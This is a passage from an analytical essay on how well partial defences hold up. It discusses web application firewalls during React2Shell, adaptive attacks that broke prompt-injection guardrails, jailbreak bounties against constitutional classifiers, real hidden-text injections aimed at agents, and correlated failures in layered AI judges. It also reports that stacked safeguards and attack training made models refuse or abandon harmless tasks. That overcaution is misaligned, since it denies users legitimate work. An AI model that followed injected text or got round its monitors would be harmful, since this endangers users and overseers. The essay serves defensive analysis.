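Filters can also cause damage. On the morning of 5 December, websites behind Cloudflare began returning error messages instead of pages. The problem lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles, according to the company's report (Cloudflare, 2025).

Cloudflare's WAF used to hold up to 128 kilobytes of a request's body in memory for inspection. Next.js accepts up to 1 megabyte by default, so Cloudflare began raising its limit to match and protect as many React users as possible. It rightly made this change gradually. But an internal tool for testing WAF rules didn't support the new limit. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so engineers switched it off, using a system that applies changes to the whole network within seconds. This change, not an attack, triggered a programming mistake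 that had gone unnoticed for years, and some of Cloudflare's older software began to answer every request with an error.

The only customers who lost service were WAF users who were on the older software and used Cloudflare's managed set of rules. Cloudflare had suffered a longer outage on 18 November, which also began with a change meant to improve security. In a follow-up plan, Cloudflare (2025) said the November outage lasted about two hours ten minutes and the later one about 25 minutes.

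These outages are not a good argument against filtering React2Shell. Most shops would rather be offline for 25 minutes than let a stranger run commands on their servers. But emergency changes to a filter are risky because they have to be made quickly, and a provider whose filter needs constant updates will make many emergency changes.

Cloudflare now wants more of its systems to "fail open", letting traffic through unchecked when something breaks instead of blocking it. The PCI Council warned in 2008 that this leaves an application exposed and that companies should think carefully before allowing it. How much this matters depends on the code behind the filter. A site that has installed the React patch can manage without its React2Shell rule for half an hour, but an unpatched site might be better off showing error messages.

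### How long the filter has to hold

The React patch also limited how long the filters had to work. Suppose a site receives 100 new attack attempts a day, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past the WAF, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through depends on when the owner installs the patch:

| Owner patches after | Attempts | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
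| 3 days | 300 | 3% |
| 30 days | 3,000 | 26% |
| 1 year | 36,500 | 97% |

The WAF is equally good in all three rows. It protects an owner who patches within three days very well, but an owner who never patches is nearly certain to suffer a break-in within a year. A real WAF may get better as its provider learns or worse as attackers learn, but an owner who patches early doesn't need to know which will happen.

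A guardrail against prompt injection is like a WAF whose owner can't patch. No coming update will remove the weakness, so the guardrail has to work for as long as the AI system is in use. The success of the React2Shell filters is good evidence that a filter can protect people for a few days or weeks while they install a fix, but much weaker evidence that it can protect them permanently.

A rule written for one flaw can help against later ones. Cloudflare reported in *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) that rules it had deployed for earlier React flaws already covered newly announced ones, though it still strongly recommended updating immediately. But some attacks never pass through the filter. Firerun's *Node.js Brotli Bug Allows RCE, and Vercel's WAF Only Covers Inbound* (2026) describes an October 2026 flaw in Node.js, which Next.js usually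 runs on. An attacker could exploit it by sending malicious data to a website, which Vercel's WAF would check, or by getting the website to fetch the data from somewhere else, which the WAF would not check. Firerun considered the WAF a good default but a poor reason to delay patching.

### Do owners wait longer when they have a WAF?

Many owners never installed the React patch. Nearly a year after the patch was released, CloudSEK's *React2Keys* described an automated campaign that was still using React2Shell and had stolen more than 50,000 passwords and access keys from over 19,000 victims. The attacker had broken into systems linked to more than 400 organisations. Arghire (2026), in *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation*, adds that the attacker was checking the credentials and stockpiling the valuable ones.

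The React2Shell figures from Vercel, Cloudflare and CloudSEK don't show whether WAFs made anyone slower to patch. A count of victims can't show why their servers were still vulnerable. Some owners may have trusted a WAF, but others may not have known that their software contained React, or may have forgotten that the server existed. The number of attacks a WAF blocked doesn't help either. Finding out whether WAFs cause delay would require comparing how quickly similar sites installed the same patch with and without a WAF, and none of these figures make that comparison.

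Comparing patch dates alone would have the same problem as the antivirus studies. Companies that pay for a WAF may also have bigger security teams that patch faster, which could hide any delay the WAF causes. Researchers might get a fairer comparison by looking at Cloudflare's free customers, who got the React2Shell rule automatically whether or not they cared about security, and similar small sites whose hosts offered no filter.

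Some delay would be reasonable. Hacktron points out that an upgrade can break a working website, so an owner may want to test it first, and a WAF makes that safer. If the daily risk is otherwise constant and the WAF cuts it to a hundredth, an owner who would have patched after one day can take 100 days before the total risk is as high as it would have been without the WAF. For React2Shell, attacks peaked in the last weeks of December, according to GreyNoise monitoring figures cited by CyberScoop, so a WAF was probably most useful in the first month. Still, an owner who waits the full year adds more risk by waiting than the WAF removed, and the WAF is responsible for that if its protection was the reason for waiting.

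Providers can make that kind of waiting harder. Vercel warned customers when their live site used a vulnerable version, offered a tool to upgrade it, and blocked new deployments of vulnerable versions. Customers could miss the warning, but if their next deployment was blocked, they had to deal with the old version before releasing anything else. When Vercel added WAF rules for later flaws in React, it told customers not to rely on them for full protection.

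## How well do AI defences hold when attackers adapt to them?

Vercel's firewall blocked millions of scripted attacks on React2Shell, but people who studied the firewall got past it at least 20 times. Tests of AI defences show a similar gap. A static test runs a defence against a fixed set of known attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works. A defence can block almost every attack in a static test and still stop hardly any from an adaptive attacker.

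### Image recognition had this problem first

Image-recognition software may mistake a cat for a lorry if someone alters the photograph in the right way, often too slightly for a person to notice. Images altered like this are called adversarial examples, and researchers published many defences against them in the 2010s.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences newly accepted at a leading machine-learning conference, all meant to stop altered images from fooling software. The standard attacks relied on the gradient, which measures how the software's answer would shift with each small change to the image. Seven of the nine defences did well against these attacks because they made the gradient hard to use, but images that fooled the software still existed. With attacks adapted to each defence, Athalye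 and colleagues beat six of the seven completely and the other partly.

Defences held up better when developers generated fresh attacks against a model throughout its training, instead of training it on a collection made in advance. This gave real protection, but only against the kinds of attack the developers had generated.

### Twelve defences for language models

Seven years later, Carlini and 13 others, many of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran a similar exercise on language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), they complained that researchers had forgotten the lesson. Most were testing their defences against old collections of jailbreaks and prompt injections, or against general-purpose attack programs given little computing power.

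Nasr and colleagues chose 12 defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a computer-optimised instruction meant to block jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Four others, including Google's Model Armor, are guardrails designed to detect attacks.

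The remaining two defences, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats a failure as a sign that the text has hijacked the model. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, they probably came from an injected instruction.

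For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked whichever of their attack methods seemed most likely to work. The automated attacks achieved these results:

| Defence | Type | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | above 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
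| Protect AI Detector | Guardrail | above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Guardrail | above 90% |
| Model Armor | Guardrail | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Guardrail | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret check | above 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |
| MELON | Secret check | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

In static tests, attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

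These percentages are shares of test cases, and the attacker could try many times in each case. The rise from 1% to above 95% therefore reflects both better attacks and more attempts. Repeated attempts alone can turn a small chance of success per attempt into near certainty. The tests also differed from one defence to another, so we can't conclude from the table that PIGuard is the best of the 12.

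The search attack succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases without any information about how the defence worked, so keeping the design secret did not help much. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable effect of the prompting defences on which types of attack succeeded.

Static scores may also be a poor way to choose between products. Nasr and colleagues remark that defences which merely report near-zero attack success rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. If that is right, a buyer who picks the guardrail with the best static score may not get the best one, or the protection that the score suggests.

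### Five hundred people against a search program

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to get past the defences. They found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a selected subset of defences and scenarios, people succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

The 100% is a collective score, in which a case counted as beaten if any contestant beat it, so it doesn't show that a typical contestant was better than the program. It is a good estimate of what happens to a defence that many people attack, such as a popular chatbot's. A small firm's e-mail assistant might face only a few attackers, who may be less inventive than the best of 500, though they could still copy a published attack.

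The contest also shows why a developer can't rely on an automated search to certify a defence. If Nasr and colleagues had used only their program, they would have counted 31% of those cases as safe. They argue that evaluators should try as hard as possible to break a defence, and that failing to break it still doesn't prove it robust.

### The price of breaking a defence

Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers have a lot of computing power. They wanted to find out whether a capable attacker could beat each defence, not how much work that would take. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in 24 hours shouldn't count as secure.

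That standard is sensible for protecting merger files or information about weapons, but it leaves out the attacker's break-even point. We can't tell from success rates achieved on a large budget whether a defence would make attacks unprofitable for an ordinary criminal. Nasr and colleagues leave the question of how cheaply attacks like theirs could be made to future work.

The search program also had an advantage against the guardrails because it received a guardrail's confidence score after each try. An attacker can get these scores by running a private copy of a freely available guardrail, but probably can't get them from a company's live system.

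Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that guardrails are easy to install and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and they call guardrails a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defence. This view is close to Schneier's defence of antivirus software, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a 90% success rate for adaptive attackers proves a guardrail is worthless.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

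The best evidence that a partial defence can be hard to beat comes from jailbreaks. Anthropic protects its Claude models with constitutional classifiers, which are guardrails trained on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden conversations. The examples are based on a written set of rules, the "constitution", which here covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an early prototype refused too many harmless questions and needed a lot of computing power. A later version refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that refused 0.05% and needed much less computing power.

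The older system checked the question and the answer separately, and attackers found ways to make each look harmless by itself. The newer systems check the two together. Glukhov and colleagues had acknowledged that their impossibility proof doesn't cover such filters, so it doesn't apply to Anthropic's newer systems. The newest system also uses the model's internal activity to decide which conversations need a closer look.

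Anthropic tested four versions by offering outsiders a bounty for jailbreaks. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a flaw as high-risk if one attack got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The last column counts attacks that got answers this detailed to all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight |
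|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Newest version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the newest version and found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to discover. By contrast, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 other defences in most of their test cases.

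The table doesn't show that the newest version is the strongest, though. At the two-stage version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 flaws on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. At the previous generation's rate, they would have produced 3.7. Even then, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none, if the flaws turn up independently. The attempts aren't independent, since one person may send thousands of variations on a single idea, and this makes the comparison even less reliable.

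The zeros in the last column need even more care. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across a whole range of forbidden requests) for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty programme had therefore found none even though such attacks existed. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* claims "no universal jailbreak yet discovered" for the newest version, but one may still be found.

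In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated way to create universal jailbreaks. The institute believes this was the first automated attack to succeed against constitutional classifiers, which had previously withstood over 3,700 hours of human effort with only one fully successful attack. The number of hours a defence withstands human attackers is less reassuring once attacks can be automated. The 3,700-hour record belongs to an earlier version of the classifiers, so the announcement doesn't show how the newest version would perform.

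A successful jailbreak may also be less useful to the attacker than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard but harmless science questions, using two disguises of the kind that had beaten the older system. The model's score fell from 74% to 32% with one disguise and to 49% with the other. Someone who needs reliable instructions for a dangerous experiment would be badly served by a model this much worse at science. But the difference between the two disguises suggests that others could reduce accuracy less.

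### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute has also measured how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two tests in which they succeeded. The first took ten minutes of expert time because an attack that was already public still worked. Six months later, another leading system took over seven hours and required a new attack.

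By then, the Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would have, so these attacks avoided the loss of accuracy that came with Anthropic's two disguises.

At $200 an hour, seven hours of work comes to about $1,400, which would not stop a well-funded group. The time required might stop a novice, who the Institute expects would take far longer. It also gives the developer more time to notice a user who keeps triggering the filters and lock them out. However, the 40-fold increase comes from comparing two systems, and others did much worse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the Institute's testers needed five hours for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content.

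More capable models aren't automatically better defended. The Institute compared models' scores on a general science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public contest, and found almost no relationship, with differences in scores accounting for about 10% of the differences in resistance. Resistance seemed to depend instead on how much effort the developer had put into protection.

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, found the same unevenness in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers built a toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. They estimated what an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which they defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology or cyber attacks.

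They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Finding one cost under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and under $300 for Grok 4.5. For Grok, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every field they tested, and $24 was enough for cyber attacks alone.

These results are compatible with the Institute's, because FAR.AI's toolkit recombined known techniques, whereas the Institute's experts could invent new ones. FAR.AI says its prices assume a low-effort attacker, and that for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. It also held back some attacks. The $14,000 is therefore the minimum cost with this toolkit, and a more skilful attacker might pay less.

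Good defences on one model protect the public less when other models are easier to jailbreak. Someone who wants help with a cyber attack and can't jailbreak Claude for $14,000 can try Grok for $24. Claude's safeguards still protect the public from misuse of any capabilities that Grok lacks, and the Institute argues that delaying access to the most capable models gives society time to prepare. But a regulator who looked only at the strongest safeguards would greatly overestimate how hard it is to misuse AI.

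### Does this help against prompt injection?

Constitutional classifiers held up much better than the 12 defences, perhaps partly because the tests differed. Nasr and colleagues gave their search program feedback and plenty of computing power, while Anthropic's bounty hunters had to attack a protected system from outside. Anthropic has also spent years and a lot of money on this one problem.

Chemical weapons misuse is probably also easier to defend against than prompt injection. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed help with a chemical weapon, so the filter can block requests on a fairly narrow subject. The Institute suggests that this is why some kinds of misuse are easier to defend against than others. An injected instruction can concern almost anything, such as deleting a file, adding a colleague to a chat or forwarding a report, and the agent's real user might ask for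 exactly the same thing.

Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections weren't obviously harmful and didn't clearly try to override the user. A guardrail couldn't have caught them without also blocking harmless text much more often. Spam filters had the same difficulty with fake invoices.

Constitutional classifiers show that enough effort can make a particular kind of attack difficult. That should give little comfort to a company that buys a guardrail for its e-mail assistant, because the guardrail has a harder job and may have had a fraction of the investment.

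### More training attacks, weaker agents

An obvious way to prepare a model for attacks nobody has seen before is to train it on as many different attacks as possible. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *PIPETTE* whether training on more attacks makes an agent safer. They used two existing attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to collect successful prompt injections against two small models on 560 practice tasks.

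Against the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. He and colleagues then trained copies of the model on each collection, either by having them imitate recordings of correct behaviour or by rewarding them for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. They did the same with the other model, Llama-8B.

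Next they tried three new attacks on each trained agent, two of which kept adapting for about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three attacks worked:

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |
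| Llama-8B, rewards | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |

The larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but only one of the differences is large. The others are only one or two tasks and could easily be chance. For Llama-8B, the two collections were nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so those rows are weak evidence about the effect of size. The first row is the main evidence for the claim that more attacks made agents easier to hijack.

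The training did not backfire, since even the weakest of the trained Qwen agents was no weaker than an agent with no training. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, explains that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The weakest trained agent resisted attacks on 21 of those tasks.

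He et al. think the attack programs got stuck, because a program that has found one working trick can collect thousands of successes by rewording it. Both programs had checks to encourage variety, but the checks compared wording, and RL-Hammer's creators had already noticed it passing them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Training a defence on such a collection is rather like blocking `'1'='1` and then `'2'='2`, which are versions of the same SQL injection.

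To test this explanation, He and colleagues used a language model to sort the attacks by technique. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well each collection's techniques could account for attacks from an unrelated source. RL-Hammer's score against Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped rising early. Their own program, which earned a reward for finding new techniques, reached about 0.6. This supports the explanation, although they had designed their program to do well on this kind of measure.

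Their complete system, PIPETTE, combines this program with a new training method. Zorz reports that ready-made attacks got through to the two small models less than 0.5% of the time on average. Adaptive attacks succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks across three models. These results look much better than those of Nasr and colleagues, but PIPETTE's own designers produced them. Most of the 12 defences also had excellent results until somebody else tested them.

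Training can also make an agent appear secure by making it less useful. An agent that gives up whenever it sees something suspicious can't carry out an attacker's instructions, but it doesn't finish the user's work either. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-8B's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 40% to 15%. PIPETTE avoided this drop with Qwen3-4B, whose rate was 62% before training and 65% after.

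### Attacks on agents in use

Experiments on small models don't show what happens to the products people use. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams demonstrated attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One team, from Manifold Security, showed that another extension in a user's browser could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's e-mail, documents and calendar.

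The Claude for Chrome demonstration is a poor example of an attacker gradually defeating a partial defence, although Constantin presents all four demonstrations as signs of one shared flaw. Claude for Chrome didn't check whether a click that started one of its built-in tasks came from the user. That is an ordinary programming mistake, and adding the check should fix it. Even a perfect guardrail against injected text might have missed the attack, because the harmful request came through the product's own buttons.

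Attackers can also adapt by staying within an agent's permissions. Poireault reports that Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor, described attacks in which an allowlist of commands made the attacker's job easier, because it already contained every command the attack needed. Fogel works for a company that sells AI security, but the point follows from how allowlists work. If an agent's allowlist includes a payment command, an attacker may still be able to choose which account it pays, which a list of approved suppliers would prevent.

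Criminals have also started to use prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to trick agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The following month, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals developing tools for such attacks.

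These websites and tools prove the threat is real, but not that it is common. To estimate the risk to a particular agent, its owner would need to know how often it reads a malicious page and how often it then follows the instructions there. If one page in a million is malicious, an agent that reads 1,000 pages a day will read a malicious one about every three years. If attackers learn which pages shopping agents visit and put their text there, an agent could read one every day.

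The owner also needs to know what kind of attacker wrote the text. A guardrail that scores well in static tests should stop most attacks by someone who copies an old injection onto thousands of websites, because this is close to a static test. Nasr and colleagues had in mind an attacker who buys the same guardrail and practises against it. Criminals who sell ready-made tools could blur this distinction, as the crypting services did for malware, because their customers get the benefit of an adaptive attack without adapting anything themselves.

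## Do several partial defences add up to a strong one?

A company that knows its guardrail misses some attacks can put another defence behind it. Engineers call this defence in depth. A nuclear plant, for example, has instruments that detect equipment faults and an emergency plan in case those aren't enough. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind relies on it in its plans against misuse. They prefer it to searching for one perfect technique because they doubt any single technique is reliable enough when a failure could be catastrophic.

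The most optimistic case for layering defences assumes that they fail independently, so their miss rates can be multiplied. Two filters that each miss 1% of attacks would then together miss 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed together. In the second case, a single technique with a 1% failure rate would be safer than all ten combined.

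*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that for AI systems "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A company that multiplies two vendors' miss rates can therefore have false confidence even if both vendors reported them honestly.

### When two filters miss for the same reason

Industrial safety engineers have a standard way to allow for shared failures. Marvin Rausand's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures*, describe two pressure sensors connected to the same pipe fitting. Either sensor can break without affecting the other, but if the fitting clogs, neither can detect high pressure. The share of a component's failures that have a common cause is called β (beta).

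The same idea works for filters. If each filter misses a share *p* of attacks, and a share β of those misses have a common cause, then

joint miss rate = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

The first term covers the attacks that get past both filters for the same reason. The remaining misses, (1 − β)*p* for each filter, are independent, so the chance of both occurring is their product. With *p* = 1% and β = 10%, the joint miss rate is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%, which is about eleven times what it would be if all misses were independent.

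| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Joint miss rate of two 1% filters |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.50% |
| 100% | 1% |

At β = 10%, a third filter would lower the joint miss rate only from 0.108% to 0.100%, because the common-cause misses get past all three. Reducing β to 5% would lower it much more. The model is a little too pessimistic here because, as Rausand points out, it doesn't allow for a common cause that defeats only two of the three layers.

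For industrial sensors, a checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives values of β between 1% and 10%. It has about 40 questions, including whether the devices are physically separate and whether they use different technology. Rausand says that looking for common causes amounts to looking for similarities, such as the same design, software or maintenance staff. The checklist's values are for equipment, though, and there is no reason to expect β to be as low for AI guardrails.

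### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by different people would fail independently, so that they could run several side by side and use the majority's answer. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported a test of that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Every version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases and compared the answers with those of a version they trusted.

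Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 of the tests, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been fewer than 130 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for one of these angles and forgot the other. The students had not copied each other, and programs from different universities shared failures, as did programs from the same university. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make the same mistakes there.

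Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested one small program and originally concluded only that using multiple versions might help less than it would if the versions failed independently, not that it was useless.

Programs written by AI show the same pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which Nogueira and colleagues gave 224 problems to 12 models. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a majority vote among five of them improved reliability by less than half as much as expected.

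### Two AI judges are worth less than two layers

AI guardrails often have a lot in common. Two vendors may start from the same base model, train it on the same public collections of attacks and use similar definitions of harm. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for layered guardrails, warns that layers that share these features "fail together".

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how much this matters for guardrails that check an AI agent's actions before they run. The test included 560 actions that a guardrail should block, such as deleting a production database. Some guardrails were "judges", language models that read the proposed action and give a verdict. Another was a set of 174 fixed rules that search the text for dangerous patterns.

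Two of the judges, both versions of Anthropic's Claude, each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%. In the common-cause formula, that corresponds to a β of about 46%. The fixed rules missed more than either judge, at 13.4%, but only 1.3% of the actions got past both the rules and one of those judges, which is about the rate expected if their misses were independent.

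Yang also converted each pair's result into a number of independent layers. Two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, depending on the pair and on how Yang counted referrals to a human. The rules plus one judge were equivalent to between 1.8 and 2.1.

Using a second judge from another company may not help much. Yang found no clear advantage for pairs from different vendors once the records showed exactly which models had answered. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors (1 would mean that the errors rose and fell in perfect step). Forecasting is a different task from spotting attacks, but the result is further evidence that models from different companies can make similar mistakes. Using more accurate models may not help either, since *Correlated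 Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more alike.

Part of the overlap probably arises because some dangerous actions look harmless to any reader, just as some parts of the radar problem were hard for any student. In Yang's estimates, this explains 32% to 62% of the excess.

An independent layer can still be weak. The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a separate set involving cloud services and similar systems, which they weren't designed for. A layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two fail independently. Improving one layer also doesn't always improve the combined defence. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's own miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A buyer who compared only the rule sets' individual scores would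 have overestimated the value of the upgrade.

Yang stresses that the result for rules and judges does not prove independence, because it rests on only seven joint misses. Better filters make this problem worse because they produce fewer joint misses to count. If two filters each miss 1% of attacks, a test on 1,000 attacks should produce on average 0.1 joint misses if the filters are independent and 1.1 if β is 10%. Even with β at 10%, there is about a one in three chance of seeing none. Butler and Finelli made a similar argument about software that lives depend on in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence at the reliability such software needs.

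### An attacker looks for the overlap

All these figures measure how often attacks from some collection get past both layers. If inputs that pass every layer are easy to find, their rarity makes little difference to an adaptive attacker.

A lock with two dials of 100 positions each has 10,000 combinations. Someone who has to guess both dials at once may need to try them all. If each dial clicks at the right position, 200 tries are enough, because the thief can solve one dial and then the other. Similarly, the difficulties of layered defences add up instead of multiplying if an attacker can tell which layer blocked an attempt and can deal with one layer without undoing progress against another. A defender can at least avoid telling the attacker which layer was responsible by giving the same refusal for every layer.

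Recent research supports the worry. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked combinations of safeguards directly, and more attacks generally got through than expected from the layers' separate results. Yang's test had no adaptive attacker, so even the good result for rules plus a judge is little evidence of how that combination would perform against someone who knows the rules and writes around them.

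### Layers that fail for different reasons

The most useful second layer is usually one that the attacker's wording can't affect. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) compares a language model to a doughnut, with a hole that nobody can fully close. It compares better prompts and extra training to sprinkles, because "a donut with or without sprinkles remains a single layer of defense". *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends layers that differ in what they observe, which models they use and what they are authorised to do.

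A limit on permissions meets this test well. Suppose the e-mail assistant can pay up to $50,000 of invoices a day, and the company lowers the limit to $500. The most an attacker can steal in a day falls by a factor of 100. A second filter that missed 1% of attacks would cut the expected loss by the same factor if its misses were independent of the first filter's. Unlike the filter, the limit works just as well against an attacker who has studied it, provided that the payment system enforces it and the assistant can't change it. The limit is less convenient for the company, because someone else now has to pay the large invoices.

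Logging and response can help after every filter has failed. A record of the assistant's payments lets the company notice a strange one and perhaps recall the money. The record should be kept where the assistant can't edit it, and somebody has to read it.

A human check adds a lot of protection if the attacker can't influence what the person sees. Suppose the assistant asks its owner to approve "the monthly payment to our usual supplier". If an injected instruction has taken over the assistant, the attacker may have written that description, in which case the owner's approval fails for the same reason as the filter. If the payment system itself displays the account number and warns that the company has never paid this account before, the owner has a real chance of catching the fraud.

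Referring actions to a human also requires someone to answer the referrals. One judge in Yang's test, recorded as GPT-5.5, referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. It missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if those referrals count as successes, which made it look like the best judge in the study, but 9.8% if they count as failures. A company with nobody to answer the referrals should plan on the higher figure, unless its system blocks each referred action until someone approves it.

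Two defences inside the AI system can also complement each other if they work in different ways. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed dangerous material from a model's training data, then added circuit-breaking, a form of training that disrupts the model's processing of harmful requests. The combination resisted some attacks better than removing the data alone.

### What a second filter still buys

A second filter still helps. With β at 10%, two 1% filters let through 0.11% of attacks, which is far more than the 0.01% that independent filters would let through but about a ninth of what one filter does. An attacker who pays for each attempt and gains nothing from failures would now need a prize worth about 925 times the cost of an attempt to break even, up from 100 times with one filter.

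The extra failures also give the defender more chances to notice the attack. In the earlier lockout example, a second filter reduces the attacker's chance of ever getting in from about 9% to about 1%, even though a tenth of the attacks it misses also get past the first filter. An adaptive attacker would do better than these figures suggest, but usually has to learn by making attempts, and on a live system each attempt may set off the alarm. An attacker who can practise on private copies of both filters avoids most of that risk. This is a reason to have at least one layer that outsiders can't buy, such as a record of what the company's own assistant normally does.

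Every layer can also block harmless work, and several layers together may block much more than any one alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around a small open model and gave it 100 harmless prompts. The strictest safeguard alone led to 39 refusals. All seven together led to 83, including 23 for prompts that were answered when each safeguard was used alone. Other models may do much better, but an owner can't find out by testing the layers separately. The owner has to test all the layers together on the company's ordinary e-mail to see whether the assistant is still useful enough to keep.

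## Do people take more risks when they feel protected?

A company that has put two filters and a payment limit on its e-mail assistant may decide to let the assistant do more, such as read personnel files, or may stop checking its replies. Taking more risk because one feels better protected is called risk compensation, and a company that does enough of it can end up worse off than with no protection. Risk compensation is a mistake only if the company is wrong about how much safety it has gained.

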